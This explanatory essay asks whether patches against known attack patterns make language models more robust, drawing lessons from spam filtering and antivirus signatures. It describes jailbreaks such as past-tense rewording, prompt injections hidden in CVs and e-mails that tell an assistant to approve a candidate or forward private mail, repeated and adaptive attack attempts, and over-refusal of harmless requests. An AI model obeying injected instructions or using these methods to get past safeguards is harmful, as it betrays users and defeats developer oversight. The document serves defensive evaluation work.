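# Do safety patches against known attack patterns make language models more robust?

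## What a safety patch is and how to tell whether it lasts

A safety patch is a change that developers make to a language model, or to the filters around it, to stop a failure that someone has found. Language models are the systems behind chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon, but people keep finding ways around that training. Some of these ways are very simple. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) showed that leading models of the time would answer many harmful questions once the user put them in the past tense.

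A developer who learns of such a gap will often collect examples of it and train the model, or a filter, to recognise them. This produces a pattern-specific patch, a safety patch built from examples of one known way of attacking. The patch may stop related attacks too, stop only the attack it was built on, or lead attackers to try other methods. If testers only repeat the original attack, the patch can look equally good in all three cases.

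### How a chat model comes to refuse

A model first learns to predict text, in the longest round of its training. Developers then turn it into an assistant, partly through refusal training, in which they fine-tune it on examples so that it declines harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this for its reasoning models. The developers give the model a prompt and a written safety policy, and record its reasoning and answer. A second model throws out the unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers to many prompts and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

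In the older version of this scheme, the grader rewarded the model for refusing when it should. Yuan and colleagues call the result brittle because the model learns to react to the intent a prompt displays. OpenAI's o3 model refused one wording of a question about pyrotechnics but fully answered another that asked for the same information. OpenAI switched to grading the answer itself for GPT-5. The grader gives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, but a refusal can score well if it offers a safe alternative.

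Developers cannot list every possible rewording of a harmful request, so, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out, they rely on the model to generalise from a few examples of each kind of harm. Attackers look for cases where the model fails to generalise.

The attacks fall into two groups, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content that the model reads, in order to turn it against the user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The attack can work because the model receives the recruiter's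 instructions and the applicant's CV as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Prompt injection is more dangerous when the model can take actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which covers the model's testing before release, describes an e-mail whose hidden text tells an assistant to forward private messages. The attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes without knowing which users will ask for a summary.

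### Where developers can apply a patch

The most thorough place to patch a model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Developers fine-tune the model again on data that includes examples of the attack paired with the correct response, a method called adversarial training. Every copy of the updated model includes the change, but making it requires a training run and can alter other behaviour unintentionally.

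Developers can also intervene in the model's internal activations, the temporary values it computes while reading and writing. Researchers have found directions in the space of these values that are associated with refusal, and pushing the activations along one of them makes the model more or less likely to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes earlier work that attributed refusal to a single direction. Anthropic initially planned to use such pushes, called "steering vectors", to limit Claude Fable 5's help with building rival frontier models. It dropped the plan within 48 hours, after users objected that the intervention would be invisible to them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

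A filter works without changing the model itself. An input filter is a separate classifier that reads a prompt and blocks it if it looks like an attack. An output filter does the same with the model's answer. A blocked request can still get an answer. For example, when one of Fable 5's biology filters fires, the system passes the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

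The quickest patch is a change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic used one in June 2026, after its tests of the new Claude models found worse answers than before in conversations about suicide and self-harm, as well as weaknesses in child safety. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 says that updates to the system prompt of its chat site largely fixed these problems, and that a fix in training was left for later models. Such a patch protects only the products that use the new prompt.

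### Counting successes

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get the forbidden result. Published figures often count something slightly different: the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several attempts worked. The gap between the two can be enormous. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

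1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If tries are independent, an attack that works 5% of the time on a single try will succeed about 64% of the time for someone who tries 20 times. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a well-known study had compared a single try of one attack with the best of 392 tries of another. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

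The same arithmetic applies to patches. If a patch cuts the success rate of each try from 5% to 1%, an attacker with 20 tries has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 64%. An attacker with 200 tries still has about an 87% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can overstate or understate the chance that one succeeds. A model resists some harmful requests better than others. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every request gets through one time in twenty, or that one request in twenty always gets through and the rest never do, in which case further attempts add nothing. Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 fall between these extremes. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of all attempts succeeded when the company's added detectors for prompt injection were off. Independent attempts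 at that rate would almost certainly have broken every scenario, but nine of the 40 held. The formula can also understate the risk from attackers who learn from each refusal, because their later attempts are better than their first. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, therefore warn against applying the formula to adaptive attacks or to requests of unequal difficulty. Outside the laboratory, repeated attempts are also more likely to be noticed.

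Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a correction for the unequal requests. They treat each request as having its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries *N*, the share of requests broken at least once is then roughly

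1 − *C* · *N*^(−α)

where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. The unbroken share shrinks as a power of *N*, far more slowly than the simple formula implies. If α is 0.4, for example, ten times as many tries still leave about 40% of the unbroken requests standing. One practical consequence is that two attacks, or two defences, can change places in a ranking as the number of tries goes up. A comparison of a model before and after a patch therefore needs the same number of tries on both sides, and preferably results for several numbers.

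Someone also has to decide what counts as a success, and that judge, usually another model, makes mistakes. If the true success rate is *a*, the measured rate will on average be

(hit rate × *a*) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − *a*))

where the hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge catches. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. Because its errors lean in different directions, it reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other. A patch can create the same illusion by changing the style of a model's answers, if the judge happens to find the new style easier to read as a refusal.

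### Four tests and a cost

Four tests, in rising order of difficulty, separate a patch that lasts from one that does not.

- *The same pattern with new requests.* The tester applies the known attack to harmful requests that the patch's examples did not include. A patch that fails here has memorised its examples.
- *Variants.* A variant is a modified form of a known attack that keeps its basic idea. If the original wrapped a request in one kind of story, a variant might use another kind.
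- *Unseen attack families.* An attack family is a group of attacks that share one basic idea, such as role-play or the encoding of text. The tester leaves whole families out of the patch's examples and then tries them.
- *An adaptive attacker.* An adaptive attack is one that somebody has designed or searched for against the particular defence in place. The attacker may see the model's weights, or only its replies, but in either case can keep adjusting.

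Passing an easier test is weak evidence that a patch will pass harder ones. In mid-2026 Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded with a new classifier. It blocks over 99% of attempts to use that method, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). This is a strong result against the reported bypass, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles unseen attack families or an attacker who sets out to beat it.

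Testers can run the first three tests as static tests, using a fixed set of attacks collected before the defence was built. Static tests are common because they take few resources and are easy to repeat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are misleading, because the attack sets are small, so developers can easily fit a defence to them, and real attackers can use other attacks. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found that on today's leading models, fixed-template disguises succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that adapted to refusals.

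A low success rate on a static test may also mean only that the attacks transferred badly, since many attacks in a fixed set were developed on other models and may not work on the one being tested. Anthropic notes that models targeted in public attack competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that were not, because contestants tailored their attacks to the models they were attacking. Adaptive tests avoid this problem, but a failed attack shows only that one attacker with one budget did not get through, and a better attacker may still do so.

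A filter that blocked everything would pass all four tests, so each test also needs a measure of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of asking how to shoot someone and asking where to shoot a good photo. A model that has learned to react to the word "shoot" will refuse both. Even small error rates matter because most prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block about a hundred harmless prompts for every attack it could catch.

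Developers sometimes choose to block harmless requests along with harmful ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse in that field could be catastrophic, then retrained the filter two months later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. A patch that lowers the attack success rate by making a model refuse more harmless requests also makes it less useful. If the attack success rate falls and the model refuses no more harmless requests than before, the patch has improved how well it distinguishes the two kinds of request.

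### Three possible outcomes

The first possibility is that the patch generalises, stopping variants and unseen families of attack as well as the one it was built on. There is decent reason to expect this, because refusal training already carries over to languages and many rewordings that were absent from its examples, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion acknowledge. The model evidently learns something broader than a list of phrases. If a patch contains enough different attacks, the easiest thing for the model to learn may be what they have in common, which is a disguised harmful request.

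A patch may instead work only against the attack pattern it was trained on. Training favours the simplest cue that separates the examples, so if all the attacks in a patch share a surface feature, the model can learn to rely on that feature alone. Kim and Kim trace over-refusal to superficial cues of this kind. A harmless user can include such a cue by accident, and an attacker can remove it just as easily. Attacks can also be reworded in endless ways, which is why David C advises wariness of any defence against prompt injection that works by blocking known bad phrases.

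Finally, a patch may displace harm, as attackers respond by switching to another method, another model or another part of the system. The reason to expect displacement is that attackers want a result and aren't attached to a particular method. Spammers, for example, changed their wording once filters began to catch it. Displacement can occur even when a patch passes every test on the model it protects, so detecting it requires tracking what attackers do as well as testing the model.

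A patch can generalise to variants of an attack and still push attackers towards another family of attacks. This displacement is not always a failure, because an attacker who moves from an easy, wide-ranging jailbreak to a difficult, narrow one can do less harm. Anthropic and several partners are working on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Quartz (2026) reports will cover how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily it can be turned into a weapon and how easily others could discover the method.

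## Spam filters and the words spammers added

E-mail providers were patching text classifiers against evasion long before chat models existed. According to Kaspersky's *The evolution of spam*, bulk advertising by e-mail appeared in the mid-1990s, and by 1997 it was enough of a nuisance to prompt the first real-time blacklist. Spammers adjusted to each new defence. Researchers documented both sides for more than a decade, and language models are too new to have a record that long.

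### From hand-written rules to word counts

Early filters relied heavily on hand-written rules. SpamAssassin, a free filter that many mail servers adopted, checks each message against hundreds of patterns, such as common misspellings of "Viagra". Each match adds to the message's score, and a message counts as spam if its total passes a threshold. Such a rule is a pattern-specific patch, written to catch a trick that somebody had noticed.

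Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, describes spending about six months on such rules. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection but also flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few per cent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages.

Graham then tried statistics. His program counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and used those counts to judge new mail. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked none of his legitimate mail. It also found clues he would never have written a rule for, such as the web code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. Researchers had published the statistical approach in 1998, and Graham told USENIX that he had only found a variant that worked well and was easy to build.

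He expected the filter to keep working because its counts would change along with the spam. If spammers respelled a suspicious word, the new spelling would soon be stronger evidence of spam than the old one, since no legitimate mail contained it. To get past the filter, they would have to make their messages look like each recipient's ordinary mail, which would make it hard to include a sales pitch.

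### How a naive Bayes filter adds up evidence

Graham's filter is a version of naive Bayes. For each word, a naive Bayes filter compares how often the word occurs in spam with how often it occurs in legitimate mail, then adds up the logarithms of those ratios:

log [P(spam | message) / P(legit | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legit)]

The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. Zero means even odds, and a positive number means spam is more likely. The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. A word that is twice as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds about 0.7, and one that is twice as common in legitimate mail subtracts the same amount. The method is called "naive" because it assumes, incorrectly, that words occur independently of one another within each kind of mail, but the filter still works well.

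Suppose a spam message scores +4.0, or odds of about 55 to 1 that it is spam, and the filter blocks any message that scores zero or higher. The spammer adds nine innocent words that score −0.5 each, which lowers the total to −0.5, so the message gets through. Recipients mark it as spam and the provider retrains the filter. Because the innocent words now appear in spam as well, their weight shrinks to −0.1 each. Nine of them now lower the score only to +3.1, and the spammer needs 41 to get the message through.

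Some legitimate mail got through only because it contained the same words. Suppose an invoice's talk of money scores +2.0 and the invoice contains six of these words. Before retraining, each word scores −0.5, so the invoice totals 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0 and arrives. Afterwards, each word scores −0.1, so the invoice totals 2.0 − 0.6 = +1.4 and the filter blocks it. This is the spam filter's equivalent of over-refusal. Meanwhile, the spammer can look for other words that still score −0.5.

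### Experiments with innocent words

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tested this kind of padding on two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, trained on 3,000 spam messages and 3,000 legitimate ones. They took one very short spam that both filters caught and made 1,000 versions of it at each padding length, from 10 to 400 random words. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes can also label messages "unsure", and it did so for 984 of the 1,000 versions padded with 50 words from a list of common English words. With 100 of these words, it passed 943 versions as legitimate. Words from a full dictionary also worked, but it took about four times as many.

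Wittel and Wu then added the original, unpadded message to SpamBayes's training data, much as a developer might patch a model against a single reported prompt. The filter still let through 735 of the 1,000 versions padded with 100 common words, and every version padded with 200. Wittel and Wu left retraining on the padded messages for later work.

A test based on one message is weak evidence. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, reran it for the SpamBayes developers and found that 319 of 1,000 versions passed with only 50 added words, but his filter had classified the base message with less confidence to begin with. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, only 0.04% of messages padded with random words got through, according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006).

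In 2005, Lowd and Meek published a much larger study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and tested them on 10,000 later ones. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights together to best separate spam from legitimate mail. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, partly because so many spammers had already used them. Better-chosen words did get spam through, as the table shows.

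| Source of the added words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common words in news, books, speech or online forums | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words common in those texts but rare in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| Words found by sending test messages to the filter | 29–59 | 9–20 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it was not the safer of the two. It gave some words very large weights, so an attacker who found the best of them needed to add only nine to get spam past it.

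Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. They padded the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, added the set to the training data with extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on another 5,000. Before retraining, the filters blocked between 63% and almost 100% less spam when it was padded. Afterwards, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had originally blocked unpadded spam. But the padding in the test appears to have come from the same word lists as the padding in the training data, so the filters were tested only on a known pattern in new messages, which is the easiest kind of test. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that success in practice depends on whether providers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

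Retraining also gives an attacker a way to damage the filter. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) described a weakness of filters that learn from each user's mail. According to a SpamAssassin (2004) presentation, the spammer fills messages with the words of ordinary conversation, and a filter that learns from them becomes more likely to treat legitimate mail as spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes useless. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the spammer can gain from this because people who keep losing real mail are likely to switch the filter off.

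### Which techniques died out

For a paper published in 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb of Georgia Tech ran SpamAssassin over several years of spam from a public archive and tracked how often messages matched each of 495 tests. *SPAM CONSTRUCTION TRENDS*, by Irwin and Friedman, reports that in Pu and Webb's study 48% of the techniques died out or almost did, 13% held steady and 39% fluctuated or followed mixed patterns. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51% of techniques as extinct, 31% as persistent and 18% as complex. The agreement on extinction is weaker than it looks because Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria. Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which also count a technique as extinct if it was consistently absent from their mail.

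Spam techniques can disappear for reasons unrelated to filters. To test whether filters contributed, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 (*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*). For nearly every release, the new rules matched fewer and fewer features of spam after the release date, which suggests that spammers noticed the rules and changed their messages. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin added a rule against them. A malformed message identifier of the kind Microsoft Outlook generates fell from 23% to 1%. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin began detecting them, and did not decline until after 2008.

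Detected tricks survive partly because spammers act separately. Some adopt the newest methods, while others keep using old mailing software or find that the old methods still work. In 2010 the newest rules were the best match for only 60% of spam, and older releases did better on the rest. Guerra and colleagues warn that a filter updated only to catch new spam may let old spam back in. The same could happen to a language model if its developers drop old attacks from the training data to make room for new ones.

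In 2003, about 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised letters with a web character code. Filters learned to detect this trick, and by 2004 its share had fallen to 0%. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with comments or other tags rose from 7% to 15%. This second trick can take many more forms than the first. The figures are consistent with spammers switching from one trick to the other, but they don't prove that the same spammers used both.

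### What reduced the spam people see

By 2006 some researchers had concluded that filters based on wording alone could not keep up with spammers. Nick Feamster, then at Georgia Tech, argued that spammers could change their text more easily than anyone could build filters, and that defenders should look at how messages travel through the network. Mail providers increasingly relied on features that were harder for spammers to change than words.

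One is the sender's identity. Sender authentication lets a receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it names. In DKIM, a widely used standard, the sending server adds a digital signature, and the domain's owner publishes the key for verifying it. Spammers adopted one authentication scheme faster than legitimate senders did, by registering new domains and authenticating them correctly. Authentication still lets a domain build a reputation that others can't use, though it doesn't show that the sender is honest. Since February 2024 Google has required authentication from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and it reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages that year.

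Providers also track the reputations of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, and blacklist those with bad ones. Spammers got around the blacklists with botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam without their owners' knowledge. At one time a spammer could rent such a machine for about $3 a month. Virus Bulletin's *An update on spamming botnets* (2009) examined two million spam messages from 2006 to 2009 and found the machines spreading widely across the range of addresses, which makes it harder to stop spam by blocking groups of neighbouring addresses.

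User reports are harder to escape because a spammer has to send the same offer to many people. Systems such as Vipul's Razor pool these reports, so a message one person flags can be blocked for everyone else. *SPAM* (2011) explains that spammers began to make each copy slightly different, but the systems could still find what the copies had in common. To get past both a pooled system and a word-based filter, a spammer has to find wording that looks innocent and also vary it from one recipient to the next.

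The reports also allow fast retraining. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message, and Microsoft could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. Some of Hotmail's techniques had worked well on a broad range of past mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. Nasr and colleagues find the same weakness in static tests of language models, which don't account for attackers adapting.

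Other measures targeted the business behind spam. In November 2008 two network operators cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, but it returned to its old level within months as the botnets' operators found new hosts. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Three banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, copied luxury goods and software in the study. Payment was harder to replace than hosting, because a seller who lost a bank had to find another willing to process the payments, whereas a spammer could register a new domain in minutes.

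Spam still makes up a large share of e-mail. In 2008 Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues cited reports that put it at more than 90%, and Kaspersky put it at about 47% for 2024, though the methods behind the two figures may differ. Most spam never reaches an inbox. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, blocking nearly 15 billion messages a day. At that rate, as many as 15 million a day could still get through.

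### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Those millions of messages are worth less to spammers than their number suggests, because spam is profitable only in bulk. Graham put the response rate at 15 per million at best. At that rate, ten million messages bring in 150 customers, and a filter that stops 99% of them leaves one or two. To recover the lost income, the spammer has to send a hundred times as many messages. Kreibich and colleagues describe filtering as pushing spammers to recruit botnets and send ever greater volumes. A filter can therefore let many messages through and still make spam less profitable.

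Someone trying to jailbreak a model may need only one answer. Even a defence that stops 99% of attempts can fail against someone who keeps trying, and they will still have the answer after the model is patched. The block rates that providers report for spam would be much less reassuring for a model that could give dangerous help.

Language model developers also get less help from users than email providers do. A spam campaign reaches millions of people who don't want it, and those who report it supply examples for the filter's next round of training. A user who jailbreaks a model has little reason to report it, so the developer has to find the jailbreak by monitoring conversations, hiring testers or reading about it online, and may collect only a few examples before writing the patch.

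Spam filters and chat models also differ in how many people share the same defence. Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter, so that a message tuned to get past one would fail against others. One spam got through his own filter because it happened to mention programming languages he often wrote about, which would not have helped it get past most people's filters. Wittel and Wu note that a filter is easier to attack when a whole organisation shares it. A popular chat model resembles a shared filter, since millions of people use the same weights, and a jailbreak that works for one person will often work for the rest.

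Prompt injection is closer to spam. An attacker who hides instructions in e-mails to thousands of people may depend on volume, has to deliver the text through channels that others control, and often needs somewhere to send the stolen data. Mail providers can block the sender, and security teams can shut down the server that collects the data, even if the model would still follow the instructions.

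## Malware signatures and programs that rewrite themselves

Malware is software that damages a computer, steals from its user or takes control of it. A virus is malware that spreads by copying itself into other programs. Unlike spam filters, which weigh many clues at once, early antivirus programs mostly looked for exact matches with malware that analysts had already caught. They are therefore an unusually pure example of patching against specific patterns.

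### What a signature matches

When an antivirus company receives a new malware sample, it creates a signature that identifies the sample and sends it to its customers' scanners. The simplest signature is a hash, a short value computed from every byte of a file. Another is a byte string, a sequence of bytes from the malware's code that the scanner looks for inside other files. Byte strings work better against viruses, because each infected program is a different file but contains the same viral code.

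Both kinds of signature are precise. If bytes were random, a 16-byte string would match at any given position about 1 time in 3 × 10^38 (256^16). Real programs are not random and often share code, so analysts have to choose a string that harmless software doesn't contain. Precision matters as much here as it does for prompt filters. On a computer with 300,000 harmless files, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 300 of them, and removing the wrong one can stop the computer from starting.

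Signatures also take little computation to check, because a scanner can search for thousands of strings in one pass without working out what a program does. But because the scanner doesn't analyze what the program does, it can miss a changed copy. Changing any byte of a file changes its hash, and changing a byte inside the matched string stops the string from matching. A virus writer can often do either without changing how the virus behaves.

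### Viruses that change their own code

Virus writers soon automated such changes. Cascade, which appeared in 1987, encrypted most of its code with a key that varied between infections, so the encrypted bytes varied too. But the virus had to decrypt itself before it could run, and the short routine that did this, the decoder, stayed the same. Scanners could search for the decoder instead.

A polymorphic virus rewrites its decoder as well. The usual first example is a virus called 1260, from 1990. Soon afterwards, a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a module that let other people make their viruses polymorphic. Such engines insert instructions that do nothing, rearrange the code or change where it stores temporary values.

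Antivirus companies got around this by having the scanner run a suspicious program in an emulator, a simulated computer, and search the memory once the program had decrypted itself. This works because every decoder, however varied, has to restore the original virus. One signature then covers every copy again, as long as the virus decrypts itself before the scanner stops the emulation.

Metamorphic viruses rewrite all of their code when they copy themselves, so they have no constant body to uncover. Zmist, from about 2001, also mixed its code into the program it infected. Metamorphic viruses are much harder to write than polymorphic ones.

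### Cohen's proof

Could a better scanner recognise every virus, however it disguised itself? Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that none can do so without error. Suppose there were a program D that could examine any other program and always determine correctly whether it was a virus. Somebody could then write a program, CV, that works as follows:

1. Run D on CV's own code.
2. If the result is "virus", infect nothing.
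3. If the result is "not a virus", infect another program.

If the detector D classifies the program CV as a virus, CV infects nothing and so is not a virus. If D classifies CV as harmless, CV infects another program and so is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no detector can always be right.

Cohen used the same method to show that no program can always tell whether two pieces of code are versions of the same evolving virus. He also extended the argument to detectors that watch behaviour. Some legitimate programs, such as a compiler that produces a new version of itself, behave like viruses under his definition.

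The theorem does not establish how often a detector must fail. A scanner that failed only on contrived programs like CV would be consistent with it, and so would one that caught every virus by blocking all software. Cohen pointed out that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, though any particular scheme can be evaded by some virus. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs his theorem with a later one, which shows that for some evolving viruses, no detector can recognise every version without error, even if it only has to detect that one virus. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and neither result rules out a scanner that works well on the malware people actually write.

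### The search for a common pattern

Cohen's proof leaves open whether real polymorphic code shares some feature that a scanner could look for. In 2007 Song, Locasto and colleagues investigated this in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*. Shellcode is a short piece of machine code that an attacker feeds into a running program through a flaw. Like a polymorphic virus, it can consist of an encrypted payload and a decoder. The decoder is the hardest part to disguise because it has to be working code.

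They first ran one piece of shellcode through six existing engines, 10,000 times each, and scored how much the decoders varied, with random bytes scoring 1.00. The engines scored between 0.07 and 0.91. Several left the same bytes in every decoder they produced, which a signature could match. But these bytes differed between engines, so a signature for one engine did not cover the others.

Song and colleagues then searched for all the forms a decoder could take in ten bytes. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates found so far, and an emulator to check whether each string modified nearby memory as a decoder does. After several weeks they had found about two million different strings, with no byte pattern common to all of them, and were still finding new ones. They concluded that defenders could not list or model the whole class, and would do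 better to model normal traffic and treat departures from it as suspicious.

This is experimental evidence, not a proof. Two million strings are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^24 possible, and the test for decoder-like behaviour required less than a full decoder must do. The finding also concerns methods that look at bytes, and provides little evidence about methods that run the code. Song and colleagues did not recommend abandoning signatures. They thought signatures would keep working for a while because defenders had become quick at producing them.

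Attackers can also try to evade detectors that model normal traffic by padding malicious code with filler, much as spammers pad their messages with innocent words. In a simulation, about 200 bytes were enough to make the code's byte frequencies resemble those of normal traffic, although the simulated attacker knew exactly what normal traffic looked like.

### How scanners coped with simple rewrites

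Commercial scanners had trouble with much cruder disguises. In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) first checked that three leading scanners caught all eight of their test viruses, which were written in Visual Basic, in their original form. They then generated between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus by renaming variables, inserting useless code, reordering instructions or encoding parts of the program, none of which changed what the virus did.

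The scanners detected renamed variants fairly well, and McAfee's caught almost all of them. Reordering and encoding caused far more misses. Christodorescu and Jha found the failures on reordered code revealing, because a scanner can undo reordering by following the order in which the instructions run. The scanners evidently treated the order of the instructions in the file as the order in which they run.

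Christodorescu and Jha also worked out which lines of code each signature depended on, by submitting altered copies to the scanner and noting which ones it still detected. The table gives results for four of the viruses. The first figure in each cell is the share of the virus's code that the signature covered, and the second is the share of variants that the scanner missed.

| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
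|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 3%, missed 12% | 41%, missed 12% | 100%, missed 75% |
| Melissa | 100%, missed 87% | 100%, missed 100% | 23%, missed 5% |
| Lucky2 | 6%, missed 85% | 100%, missed 100% | 22%, missed 53% |
| Yovp | 7%, missed 56% | 100%, missed 100% | 20%, missed 38% |

Signatures that covered the whole virus missed at least 75% of the variants. Shorter ones usually did better, but Norton's signature for Lucky2, a single line of code, still missed 85%. Short signatures are also more likely to match harmless files. While Christodorescu and Jha were editing their paper, an antivirus program quarantined the draft because it contained their table of signatures.

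Eight script viruses are a small sample, and Christodorescu and Jha warn against using the results to rank the scanners. Still, all three products had up-to-date signatures, and certification tests of the time would not have revealed the problem. The testing laboratories required scanners to detect every virus on a list of viruses known to be spreading, and at least 90% of the viruses held only in collections. These were static tests on known samples, so a scanner could pass them without recognising any variants.

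### Detectors that learn, and tests that hid their decay

Machine learning seemed to offer a way round this, since a detector trained on many samples might learn what malware has in common. By the late 2010s, researchers were reporting near-perfect results for malware on Android phones. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of this success came from how the researchers had run their tests.

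The usual measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers typically shuffled their apps, trained a detector on most of them and tested it on the rest. Shuffling mixes the dates, so a detector can be trained on malware from 2016 and then tested on malware from 2014. More importantly, malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a shuffled training set is likely to include at least one member of every family in the test. In actual use, new families keep appearing after the detector has been trained.

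Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. With shuffled data, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. DREBIN's recall was 0.48, so it missed about half of the malware.

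Datasets with an unrealistically high share of malware had inflated published scores further. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware, whereas most real Android apps are harmless. A detector that often flags harmless apps as malware can still have high precision if the data contains few harmless apps.

Retraining recovered much of the loss. The table shows the scores over the two test years for different amounts of monthly retraining. The last column shows how many working days people would need to label the apps, based on an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day.

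| Apps labelled over two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 | 9 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.66 | 90 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 900 |

Labelling the 10% of apps with the least certain classifications achieved about nine-tenths of the gain from labelling every app. But even after full retraining, both detectors scored well below their results on shuffled data, because each month still included malware that was not in their training data.

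Not all of the decay was due to malware writers dodging detectors. Android and ordinary apps also changed over the same years, which makes old training data less useful. The speed of decay also varies by field. In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) confirmed the problem on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 but found less drift in Windows malware and malicious PDF files.

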